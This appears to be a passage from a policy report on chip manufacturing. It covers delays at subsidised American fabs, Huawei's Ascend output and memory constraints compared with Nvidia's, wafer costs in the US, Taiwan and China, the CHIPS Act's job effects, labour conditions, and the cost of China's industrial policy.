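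TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans to build 13 fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Its Taichung fab for 1.4-nanometre chips should start mass production in 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. TSMC plans to use the 1.4-nanometre process in Arizona too but has not said when.

### Why American fabs ran late

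The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 review gives several reasons for delays at subsidised plants.

| Plant | Production date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024, then 2025 | Waiting for an award |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026, then 2028, now 2027 | Uncertainty over the award, then strong demand |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026, then 2030 | Too little demand |
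| Micron, New York | 2028, then 2030 | Environmental review, shortages of labour and supplies |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2027, then 2028 | Change of site |

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. It delayed full production in December 2023, four months before it received preliminary terms and a year before its final award. Trade publications suggested that the lack of subsidy money was one cause. Samsung was pressing the government to pay faster at the time, so it had a reason to encourage that explanation. Still, TSMC also cited uncertainty over its award when it delayed its second Arizona fab. A company may wait for a promised subsidy because starting without it would weaken its case for needing the money. The government could have avoided some of this delay by deciding sooner.

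Intel's Ohio fab shows that a subsidy does not guarantee a factory will open on time. Intel once planned to start production there in 2025, according to TrendForce, but later moved the date to 2030, a delay of about five years, citing its business needs and market demand. In July 2025 it said it might cancel the fab if it could not find more customers. The government has since paid out Intel's whole grant. As of June 2026 Intel was still building the fab, but the CRS review lists no earlier opening date.

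Micron's two-year delay has several overlapping causes, and nobody can say how much each one contributed. The project needed an environmental review, despite the exemption for other fabs, because the company wants to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Federal officials gave Micron feedback on its plans to limit the damage, and work began only in January 2026. County officials blamed shortages of labour and supplies, while Micron said it had based the new date on how long other companies' fabs had taken, including TSMC's. This may be the most harmful delay on the list for AI, because memory chips are scarcer than logic chips.

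Amkor moved its packaging plant to another site in the same city after residents complained that chemicals might contaminate their water. The city said the reasons were market demand and a larger project.

### What a wafer yields

A fab can run well and still add little to the supply of AI hardware. In 2026, TSMC's first Arizona fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products such as phones and watches. In China, SMIC has more advanced logic capacity than Huawei's accelerators need, even though many of its dies fail.

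Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of these chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Under the simple yield formula given earlier, that defect density is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

Huawei seems to have designed its latest accelerator around this problem. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. The table uses the same invented defect density for both chips and leaves out dies lost at the edge of the wafer and failures in packaging. Performance is relative to Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022.

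| For one wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 106 | 177 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 19 | 62 |
| Two-die accelerators | 9 | 31 |
| Performance of each, H100 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total performance, H100 = 1 | 7 | 16 |

The newer chip is slower on this measure, but each wafer produces more than three times as many chips and about twice as much total computing power. Real yields may be higher, partly because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

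Epoch AI expects roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 31 accelerators per wafer, they would need about 34,000 wafers, or fewer than 3,000 a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase this capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Outsiders don't know SMIC's capacity well, but either figure would be enough to make the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects.

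### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei will produce about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4% as much computing power, according to Epoch AI's median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average performance, H100 = 1 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total performance, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's 1.5 million units are 25% of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but each is on average about 15% as powerful, so their combined computing power is about 3.8% of Nvidia's. Comparing units alone would overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's by a factor of nearly seven.

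Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. The estimate uses peak arithmetic speed, which favours Huawei because Nvidia's software lets customers use more of a chip's computing power. But it also ignores Huawei's strength in linking large numbers of weaker chips into one system. Huawei compares better on price, though it still trails Nvidia. At about $20,000, the best version of the Ascend 950 would deliver 0.10 trillion operations per second per dollar, compared with 0.34 for Nvidia's B300.

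The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 its lead in HBM should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to about nine times. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power, because Huawei's weaker chips would offset much of China's progress in making memory.

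Production time makes the HBM shortage last longer than capacity figures suggest. CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. The year-end rate equals 360,000 wafers a year, but if CXMT increases production steadily, it will start only about 210,000 in 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator, so only the 86,000 or so wafers started by the end of July can end up in accelerators that year. Wafers started in late 2025 add at most 25,000, bringing the total to about 111,000, less than a third of the annualized year-end rate.

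A long production time delays increases in output, but it does not reduce output once a factory runs at a steady rate, since finished chips then come out as fast as new wafers go in. If SMIC doubled its Ascend wafer starts in July and production took eight months, the extra accelerators would arrive the following March.

### How earlier forecasts held up

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips have differed by a factor of about four. One widely reported figure was 200,000. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called that far too low and estimated 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, which supports the higher figure, although neither estimate is an official count.

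Their forecast for 2026 looks worse at first. They predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM that smugglers supplied in 2025 | 430,000 |
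| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Slower memory of other kinds | 750,000 |

The forecast for Chinese-made HBM was therefore almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues went wrong because they expected the foreign stockpile to run out sooner and thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. But Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for processing the user's input, which depends less on fast memory than other stages of running a model. That version added 750,000 chips to the count but much less to the supply of accelerators that can do every kind of AI work.

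Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are also estimates. The figure of 750,000 comes from a report of Huawei's own target, and the figures for smuggled memory are highly speculative. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. As a rough check, dividing this revenue by Epoch AI's unit estimates gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, which is a plausible fall if half the chips use cheaper memory.

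### Where Chinese output grows fast

China has done much better in ordinary memory and in mature logic, where it already has more capacity than any other economy. Mature chips contribute little to AI accelerators, but servers need them for power supplies and other supporting parts. Cars and factories need them too.

CXMT has quickly narrowed the gap with its foreign rivals in ordinary DRAM, and was only a couple of years behind them by September 2025. That month, Patel and colleagues expected it to make just under 15% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026, close to Micron's output. Its share of DRAM sales was about 8% in early 2026, but both figures can be right because CXMT sells hardly any HBM and probably earns less from each wafer than its rivals.

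Forecasts of CXMT's growth have also risen sharply. Patel and colleagues expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Analysts now expect about 1 million by then, which would be triple its capacity at the end of 2026. The figures that Epoch AI uses imply a capacity of about 330,000 at that point.

China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's DRAM wafers, according to Patel and colleagues, but CXMT first has to convert its production lines and learn to stack the dies with few defects. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case in which all Chinese companies together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, compared with the nearly 100 million expected from Nvidia in 2028.

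## What it costs and what it asks of workers

Machines account for well over two-thirds of the cost of a processed wafer, and chipmakers in the United States and Taiwan buy them from the same suppliers at much the same prices. This limits how much the cost of a wafer can differ between the two places. The remaining differences come mainly from construction, how well a fab runs and how much of the cost the government pays.

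### From the 2020 estimate to Arizona

Much of the debate over the CHIPS Act relied on a 2020 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. They estimated that building a new fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and 37–50% more than in China. At the time, the industry was seeking subsidies, TSMC had not started building in Arizona, and Congress had not created the tax credit.

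| Cost | United States | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | About twice Taiwan's, according to Exyte | Low, with experienced crews | Low |
| Equipment | World prices | World prices | World prices where exporters may sell; domestic machines are often less reliable |
| Labour | About three times Taiwan's | Under 2% of the cost of a wafer | Lower wages than in the United States |
| Power for industry | About 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 | About 13 cents after an October 2024 increase | Varies by province, with some local discounts |
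| Main incentives | 35% tax credit, plus some grants | 5% tax credit on advanced machines | Tax holidays, state equity, cheap land |

Suppose a fab's machines cost $15 billion, and its building costs $5 billion in the United States or $2.5 billion in Taiwan. Before tax credits, the American fab would cost 14% more. But its owner could claim up to $7 billion in credits, compared with at most $750 million in Taiwan. With the maximum credits, the fab would cost $13 billion in the United States and nearly $17 billion in Taiwan.

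The difference in electricity prices is small relative to the price of a wafer. A fab that draws 150 megawatts all year would pay about $105 million for power at the American price and $171 million at the Taiwanese one. If it makes 20,000 wafers a month, the American fab saves about $270 on a wafer that might sell for $15,000.

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in Arizona than in Taiwan vary widely. Morris Chang has said that chips from TSMC's existing site there cost 50% more to make than chips from Taiwan, according to *TSMC's U.S.-Made Chips Might Not Be That Expensive* in Barron's. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, puts the difference at just under 10% per wafer. TechInsights thinks the higher estimates describe a company's first fab on a new site, with untrained staff. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in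 July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost AMD 5% to 20% more.

How much more it costs to make wafers in Arizona than in Taiwan depends on whether the TechInsights figure already includes the tax credit. If machines make up two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, the original 25% credit cuts that cost by about 17%. If the 10% gap TechInsights found includes the credit, an Arizona wafer would cost about 32% more than a Taiwanese one without it, which is close to the industry's old estimate. If TechInsights left the credit out, TSMC's subsidised Arizona wafers may already be cheaper than its Taiwanese ones.

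A 10% difference in the price of logic dies would barely affect the price of AI hardware. Logic dies make up about 14% of what designers spend on components, so paying 10% more for them would raise the component bill by only about 1.4%.

### What TSMC's margins show

TSMC's accounts suggest a larger cost penalty for producing abroad, at least while new fabs are starting up. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast that its overseas fabs would lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 points later. On that quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion, 2.5 points is about $1 billion.

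If the overseas fabs brought in a fifth of TSMC's revenue, a hypothetical share, their margin would have to be 12.5 points below that of the Taiwanese fabs, so their costs per dollar of sales would be about 42% higher. If they brought in only a tenth, their costs would have to be 84% higher. Neither result fits a 10% gap. This is partly because a new fab bears the full cost of its machines before it has many good wafers to sell. Some overseas fabs, such as the first one in Kumamoto, also make older chips, which probably earn less wherever they are made.

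The forecast rises over time partly because TSMC will make more of its chips abroad, so the rise doesn't imply that Arizona is becoming less efficient. Arizona began to reduce TSMC's margins in the second quarter of 2025, when it accounted for most of a loss of slightly over one percentage point, according to TSMC (2025). The effect has been smaller than TSMC once expected, and later that year the company cut its full-year forecast of the margin loss from all overseas fabs from 2–3 points to 1–2, according to a transcript on Stock Alarm.

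TSMC can afford this, as its gross margin rose from 58.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 67.7% a year later, even with the overseas fabs. It expected the launch of its 2-nanometre process to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, more than the overseas fabs. The margin slipped in the third quarter, but profit still reached a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

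The Arizona subsidiary is also profitable. It earned NT$36.1 billion (about $1.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as TSMC's fab in Nanjing, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Its profit fell by 8.2% between the first and second quarters, and analysts expect more pressure on profit as TSMC writes off the cost of further fabs. These profits are good evidence that a subsidised American fab can make money during an AI boom, but weaker evidence about costs, since TSMC can charge more for American chips when demand for them is high.

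### Low yields in China

China has cheap construction and labour, but it loses much of that advantage on advanced chips because so many of them fail. In the earlier yield examples, 45% of large accelerator dies worked at the lower defect density and 12% at the higher one. A foundry with the higher defect density would have to process each wafer for about a quarter of its rival's cost to make working dies at the same cost. Lower wages could not plausibly save that much, because machines account for most of the cost.

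The limited public information about Chinese prices supports this. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for chips on its 7- and 5-nanometre processes. That figure is old, and SMIC's yields have probably improved since. Chinese fabs can compete on price for mature chips, whose yields are high almost everywhere.

### Where wages matter

In a running fab, an expensive engineer costs less than an idle machine. A $200 million lithography machine written off over five years costs about $4,600 an hour, whether or not it is working. If it breaks down at midnight and nobody repairs it until 8 a.m., the delay wastes about $37,000. Chang has argued that Taiwan has an advantage because its engineers will come in at night, but an American fab can get the same result by paying for a night shift.

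Even if American labour costs three times as much as Taiwanese labour, the difference adds at most about 4% to the cost of a wafer. Construction relies much more on labour. If wages make up 40% of the cost of a building, a 20% rise in wages adds 8% to that cost. The same rise adds about 0.4% to the cost of a wafer.

Server assembly is between the two. Suppose an assembler sells a rack for $3 million, after paying $2.8 million for parts and $60,000 in wages. If wages tripled, the rack would cost only 4% more to make, which an AI company would hardly notice. But the assembler would lose $120,000 of the $140,000 it had left for other expenses and profit. This helps explain why assemblers prefer places like Mexico unless tariffs or customers push them elsewhere.

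### Jobs from the CHIPS Act

The best evidence on the Act's effect on jobs comes from Erten and colleagues, who used quarterly employment records from 2015 to early 2025. They compared counties that already had a chip facility with counties that had other high-tech employment, and counties that already had a fab with counties that had chip facilities but no fab. In each case they weighted the comparison counties so that employment in both groups had followed a similar path before June 2021, then measured how far the groups diverged afterward.

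| Estimated effect per affected county | Any chip facility | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Number of affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Chip jobs | 110 more (12.7%) | 180 more (11.8%) |
| Non-residential construction jobs | 136 more | 203 more |
| Jobs making other inputs for chips | 54 more | No clear change |
| All jobs in the county | No clear change | Weak evidence of a 2.2% rise |

Multiplying the chip jobs added in each county by the number of affected counties gives 16,390 jobs nationally in the first comparison and 14,940 in the second. Including construction and related industries brings the total to between 30,000 and 46,000, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026). In 2021 the industry had forecast 42,000 new jobs in chipmaking alone.

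Nearly all the hiring took place before President Biden signed the Act in August 2022. It began around June 2021, when the Senate passed a precursor bill, and levelled off about the time of the signing. Chipmakers' shares had already jumped on May 19, 2021, the day after the bill's sponsor filed it. The Commerce Department made its first final award only in September 2024, so the study measures how companies reacted to the prospect of money.

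Two economists raised serious objections in comments published with the study. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties have almost no chip jobs, never more than 3,000 in total. The estimate is therefore close to the raw rise in employment in the affected counties, and the comparison does little to rule out other causes. About a quarter of American chip workers are also missing from the county data, because the government withholds figures that could identify individual companies.

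The main alternative explanation is the global chip shortage. Erten and colleagues argue that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, so it doesn't explain why hiring took off in mid-2021. But companies may have needed those five or six months to plan an expansion and recruit for it. Erten and colleagues also note that employment in Canada's small chip industry did not rise in the same way. Chodorow-Reich found that German chip employment did rise similarly, once he removed jumps caused by changes in how statisticians classified factories. But he also found that American chip employment grew faster than employment in similar industries would predict. The shortage may have made companies expand, and the promise of subsidies may have persuaded some to do so in the United States.

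Pinelopi Goldberg questions how long the jobs lasted. Chip employment rose from about 185,000 before the precursor bill to 203,000 after the Act, but fell to roughly 190,000 by early 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel. That reversed about 13,000 of the 18,000 added jobs. The decline makes the study poor evidence of permanent jobs, though it doesn't prove that the Act's effect disappeared, since employment might have fallen even lower without it.

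Verhoogen drew a stronger conclusion in an interview with Ekelund (2026), in *New SIPA Research Finds that the CHIPS Act Created Jobs*, saying the results showed that the Act was not "corporate welfare" because companies were not simply taking money for things they would have done anyway. The results count against the claim that companies ignored the subsidies, but they don't show that any particular fab needed its grant. Some companies could have hired more because of the subsidies while others received large windfalls.

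The study also misses new fabs in counties that had no chip industry before. It estimates that wages in fab counties were 15% higher, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. In the discussion of the paper, Erten said that preliminary data showed that most wage gains went to workers who were more likely to be white, male and college-educated. The fab counties were already larger and better paid than the others, so the Act probably did little for regions that had fallen behind.

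### The cost of each job

The public cost per job depends mostly on what one counts. The last row below includes both the grants and the hypothetical $96 billion tax credit described earlier.

| Public money | Cost per job, 15,000 chip jobs | Cost per job, 45,000 jobs in all |
|---|---|---|
| $13.1 billion paid by April 2026 | $870,000 | $290,000 |
| $30.7 billion awarded by January 2025 | $2 million | $680,000 |
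| $30.7 billion awarded plus a $96 billion tax credit | $8.4 million | $2.8 million |

None of these is quite right. The study counted jobs that appeared before the government had paid anything. Most of the money is for fabs that had not yet opened, so the study could not count their workers. The annual cost also depends on how long a job lasts. A $2 million job costs $100,000 a year if it lasts 20 years, but $500,000 a year if it lasts four.

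Cost per job is useful for testing politicians' claims about employment. If jobs were the main aim, almost any labour-intensive programme would create more of them for the same money. But a fab would score better on this measure if it hired more people to do the same work, and the measure excludes the value of having chips during a blockade.

Erten and colleagues suggest counting new jobs as a reduction in the net cost of a secure supply, because new workers pay taxes and claim fewer benefits. That is reasonable when many people are unemployed. But in 2021 and 2022 the American labour market was the tightest in decades, so many of the new chip workers probably left other jobs.

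### Skills, unions and visas in the United States

The Semiconductor Industry Association has forecast that chip manufacturing and design will add about 115,000 jobs between 2023 and 2030, and that 67,000 of them (58%) will go unfilled. That growth looks optimistic after employment fell in 2024, and the association has an interest in public money for training. But layoffs at one company don't rule out shortages elsewhere, since an office worker who leaves Intel doesn't have the skills to install etching machines in Phoenix.

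The US government has put little of its CHIPS Act money into training. According to the Congressional Research Service, thirteen companies with awards received a total of $293 million for training, less than 1% of the grants. New York State has put $200 million into its own training centres for advanced manufacturing.

TSMC's dispute with Arizona's building unions was partly about who should fill such gaps. In 2023 the company planned to bring in specialists from Taiwan to install equipment in its first fab. A local pipefitters' union petitioned Congress to block about 500 visas, arguing that American workers could do the job and that TSMC was using the fab's delay as an excuse to hire cheaper labour.

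TSMC and the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council settled in December 2023. TSMC agreed to support a training programme, and the council accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. The settlement fits the evidence fairly well. A pipefitter who has worked on hospitals has most of the skills a fab needs, but in 2023 most of the people who could teach the rest were in Taiwan. As more fabs open in Phoenix, TSMC should need fewer specialists from abroad to teach local workers.

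Relations inside the fab have also been difficult. In a 2024 lawsuit in a California federal court, current and former employees accused TSMC of favouring Taiwanese staff in hiring and promotion. TSMC says it hires and promotes without regard to nationality. The allegations are unproven, but they suggest that a fab's working culture may be harder to move abroad than its machines.

US immigration policy has made it harder to bring in specialists. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. That month immigration agents also detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant under construction in Georgia, many of them there to install equipment. Chipmakers rely on the same kind of short visits by foreign engineers, so these restrictions work against the government's own subsidies for fabs.

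The CHIPS Act also set conditions meant to benefit workers. Companies had to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage, and applicants for more than $150 million had to plan child care for construction and factory staff. Erten and colleagues see such terms partly as a social experiment and partly as a concession made to reach a political compromise. They concede that it is hard to explain why only chip companies should provide child care. Chodorow-Reich thinks the conditions probably contributed to delays. There seems to be no good estimate of what the conditions cost or how many workers they helped.

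### Working hours and recruitment in China

Chinese law sets a standard 40-hour week and normally limits overtime to 36 hours a month, which allows about 48 hours a week on average. Official statistics put the average week at Chinese companies at about 49 hours in 2024. Technology companies became known for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or up to 72 hours.

In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and its labour ministry published ten model cases to make clear that 996 schedules (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) are illegal. In one, a delivery company had dismissed a worker for refusing to work these hours, and arbitrators awarded the worker 8,000 yuan. That is a small penalty for a large employer, and a worker has to be willing to bring a case. Official evidence on chip engineers' hours is scarce, so we can't assume that every Chinese fab uses 996 schedules.

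China's official pay statistics don't list chip engineers separately. In 2023, average pay at urban employers outside the private sector was about 104,000 yuan in manufacturing and 232,000 yuan in software and IT. Chipmakers compete with software companies for many of the same graduates, and those with state backing have sometimes paid far more for foreign experience. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that HSMC, the failed Wuhan venture, and a related company had hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC, offering up to two and a half times their previous pay.

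Taiwan and South Korea treat some of this recruitment as a crime. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegally recruiting Taiwanese engineers. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as cover. A month earlier, a Seoul court had sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory technology to CXMT. A company can learn in a few months from recruited engineers what it might take years to learn from its own production. The engineers who move often benefit, but their home country loses part of what it spent on training them, and stolen designs are a more serious loss.

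The best evidence on working conditions in server assembly comes from phone factories run by similar companies. In 2019 Apple and Foxconn admitted that agency workers exceeded China's legal limit of 10% of staff at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant. *Dying for an iPhone* (2020), by the sociologists Jenny Chan, Mark Selden and Pun Ngai, documents long overtime and harsh discipline at Foxconn's Chinese plants, mostly in the early 2010s. Server factories make fewer and far more expensive products, so they may treat skilled staff better, but there is little independent research on them.

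### South Korea's 52-hour week

South Korea limits the working week to 40 hours plus 12 of overtime. Chipmakers and conservative legislators wanted to exempt research engineers, and this proposal delayed the Semiconductor Special Act until legislators dropped the exemption. Supporters argued that developing a chip involves bursts of intense work that don't fit a weekly limit, and that competitors in Taiwan and the United States face looser rules. Unions replied that the law already allows exceptions and that tired engineers make mistakes.

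The government had already loosened those exceptions. In March 2025 it let chip companies apply to extend research staff's hours for six months at a time instead of three, with weeks of up to 64 hours in the first three months. Workers have to agree, though an engineer may find it hard to refuse a manager.

The record of South Korea's chipmakers weakens the case for an exemption from the 52-hour limit. SK hynix took the lead in HBM while Samsung fell behind under the same limit, so the limit can't explain why one did so much better than the other. Longer hours might still help at particular moments, such as just before a customer tests a new chip.

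### China's bill for industrial policy

The best estimate of what industrial policy costs China comes from *Industrial Policy in China* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao. It puts the combined cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of GDP a year across all favoured industries. For 2024 that would be more than 5 trillion yuan.

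Most of that money moves from taxpayers, savers and local governments to companies, so it is not lost to the economy. The economy loses output when support keeps workers and capital in companies that produce less with them than others would. The IMF economists estimate that this misallocation lowers China's total factor productivity by 1.2%. If output fell by the same proportion, China would lose about 1.6 trillion yuan a year.

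Ernest Liu's study found nearly the opposite, with a benchmark gain of 3.6%. Liu's data are from 2007, and the IMF's are more recent. China has subsidised many downstream industries since 2007, including electric cars, so both findings could be correct for their own periods.

China's local governments bear much of the cost. At the end of 2023, the finance ministry counted 14.3 trillion yuan of "hidden" (off-the-books) local debt. In November 2024 Beijing announced that local governments could swap 10 trillion yuan of it for cheaper official debt. Most of this borrowing paid for roads, housing and other infrastructure, and chip subsidies account for only a small part of it. But a city short of money can no longer support a struggling fab as easily as Hefei supported CXMT.

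Competition between provinces also pushes down prices. If each province keeps its own producer alive, none closes when there is too much capacity, and all cut prices to keep their machines running. DiPippo and colleagues find that duplicate local subsidies have contributed to overcapacity. China's factory-gate prices fell year on year in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025, and industrial profits fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Weak demand at home, especially after the property crash, was another major cause of these declines.

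In chips, the effect is clearest in silicon carbide, a material used in power chips for electric cars. Chinese producers expanded quickly and wafer prices collapsed. Wolfspeed, the American power-chip maker, was still waiting for its CHIPS Act grant when it filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, though it also had heavy debts and had counted on faster growth in car sales. Memory prices have risen during the AI boom, so Chinese chipmakers' profits are not always thin.

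China's cheap exports also increasingly provoke tariffs. Its surplus in manufactured goods is about 10% of its GDP, a share DiPippo and colleagues consider similar to Germany's or South Korea's. But China's economy is so large that other countries have to absorb far more goods.

Chinese planners can reply that the IMF's estimate omits benefits the policy is meant to bring. The estimate is based on where labour and capital are most productive today, so it excludes safety from foreign controls and includes little or none of the later gain from know-how. If industrial policy lowered output by 1.2% but raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, output would catch up after about 12 years, and China would need roughly another 12 to make up for the output lost in the meantime. Nobody has shown that the policy adds that much to growth, and the studies of subsidised Chinese companies found little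 sign of faster productivity growth.

The security argument is stronger, but it justifies only part of the spending. Because of export controls, China might reasonably spend a good deal to make its own chips and chipmaking equipment. But no foreign government has threatened to cut off China's supply of solar panels or electric cars.
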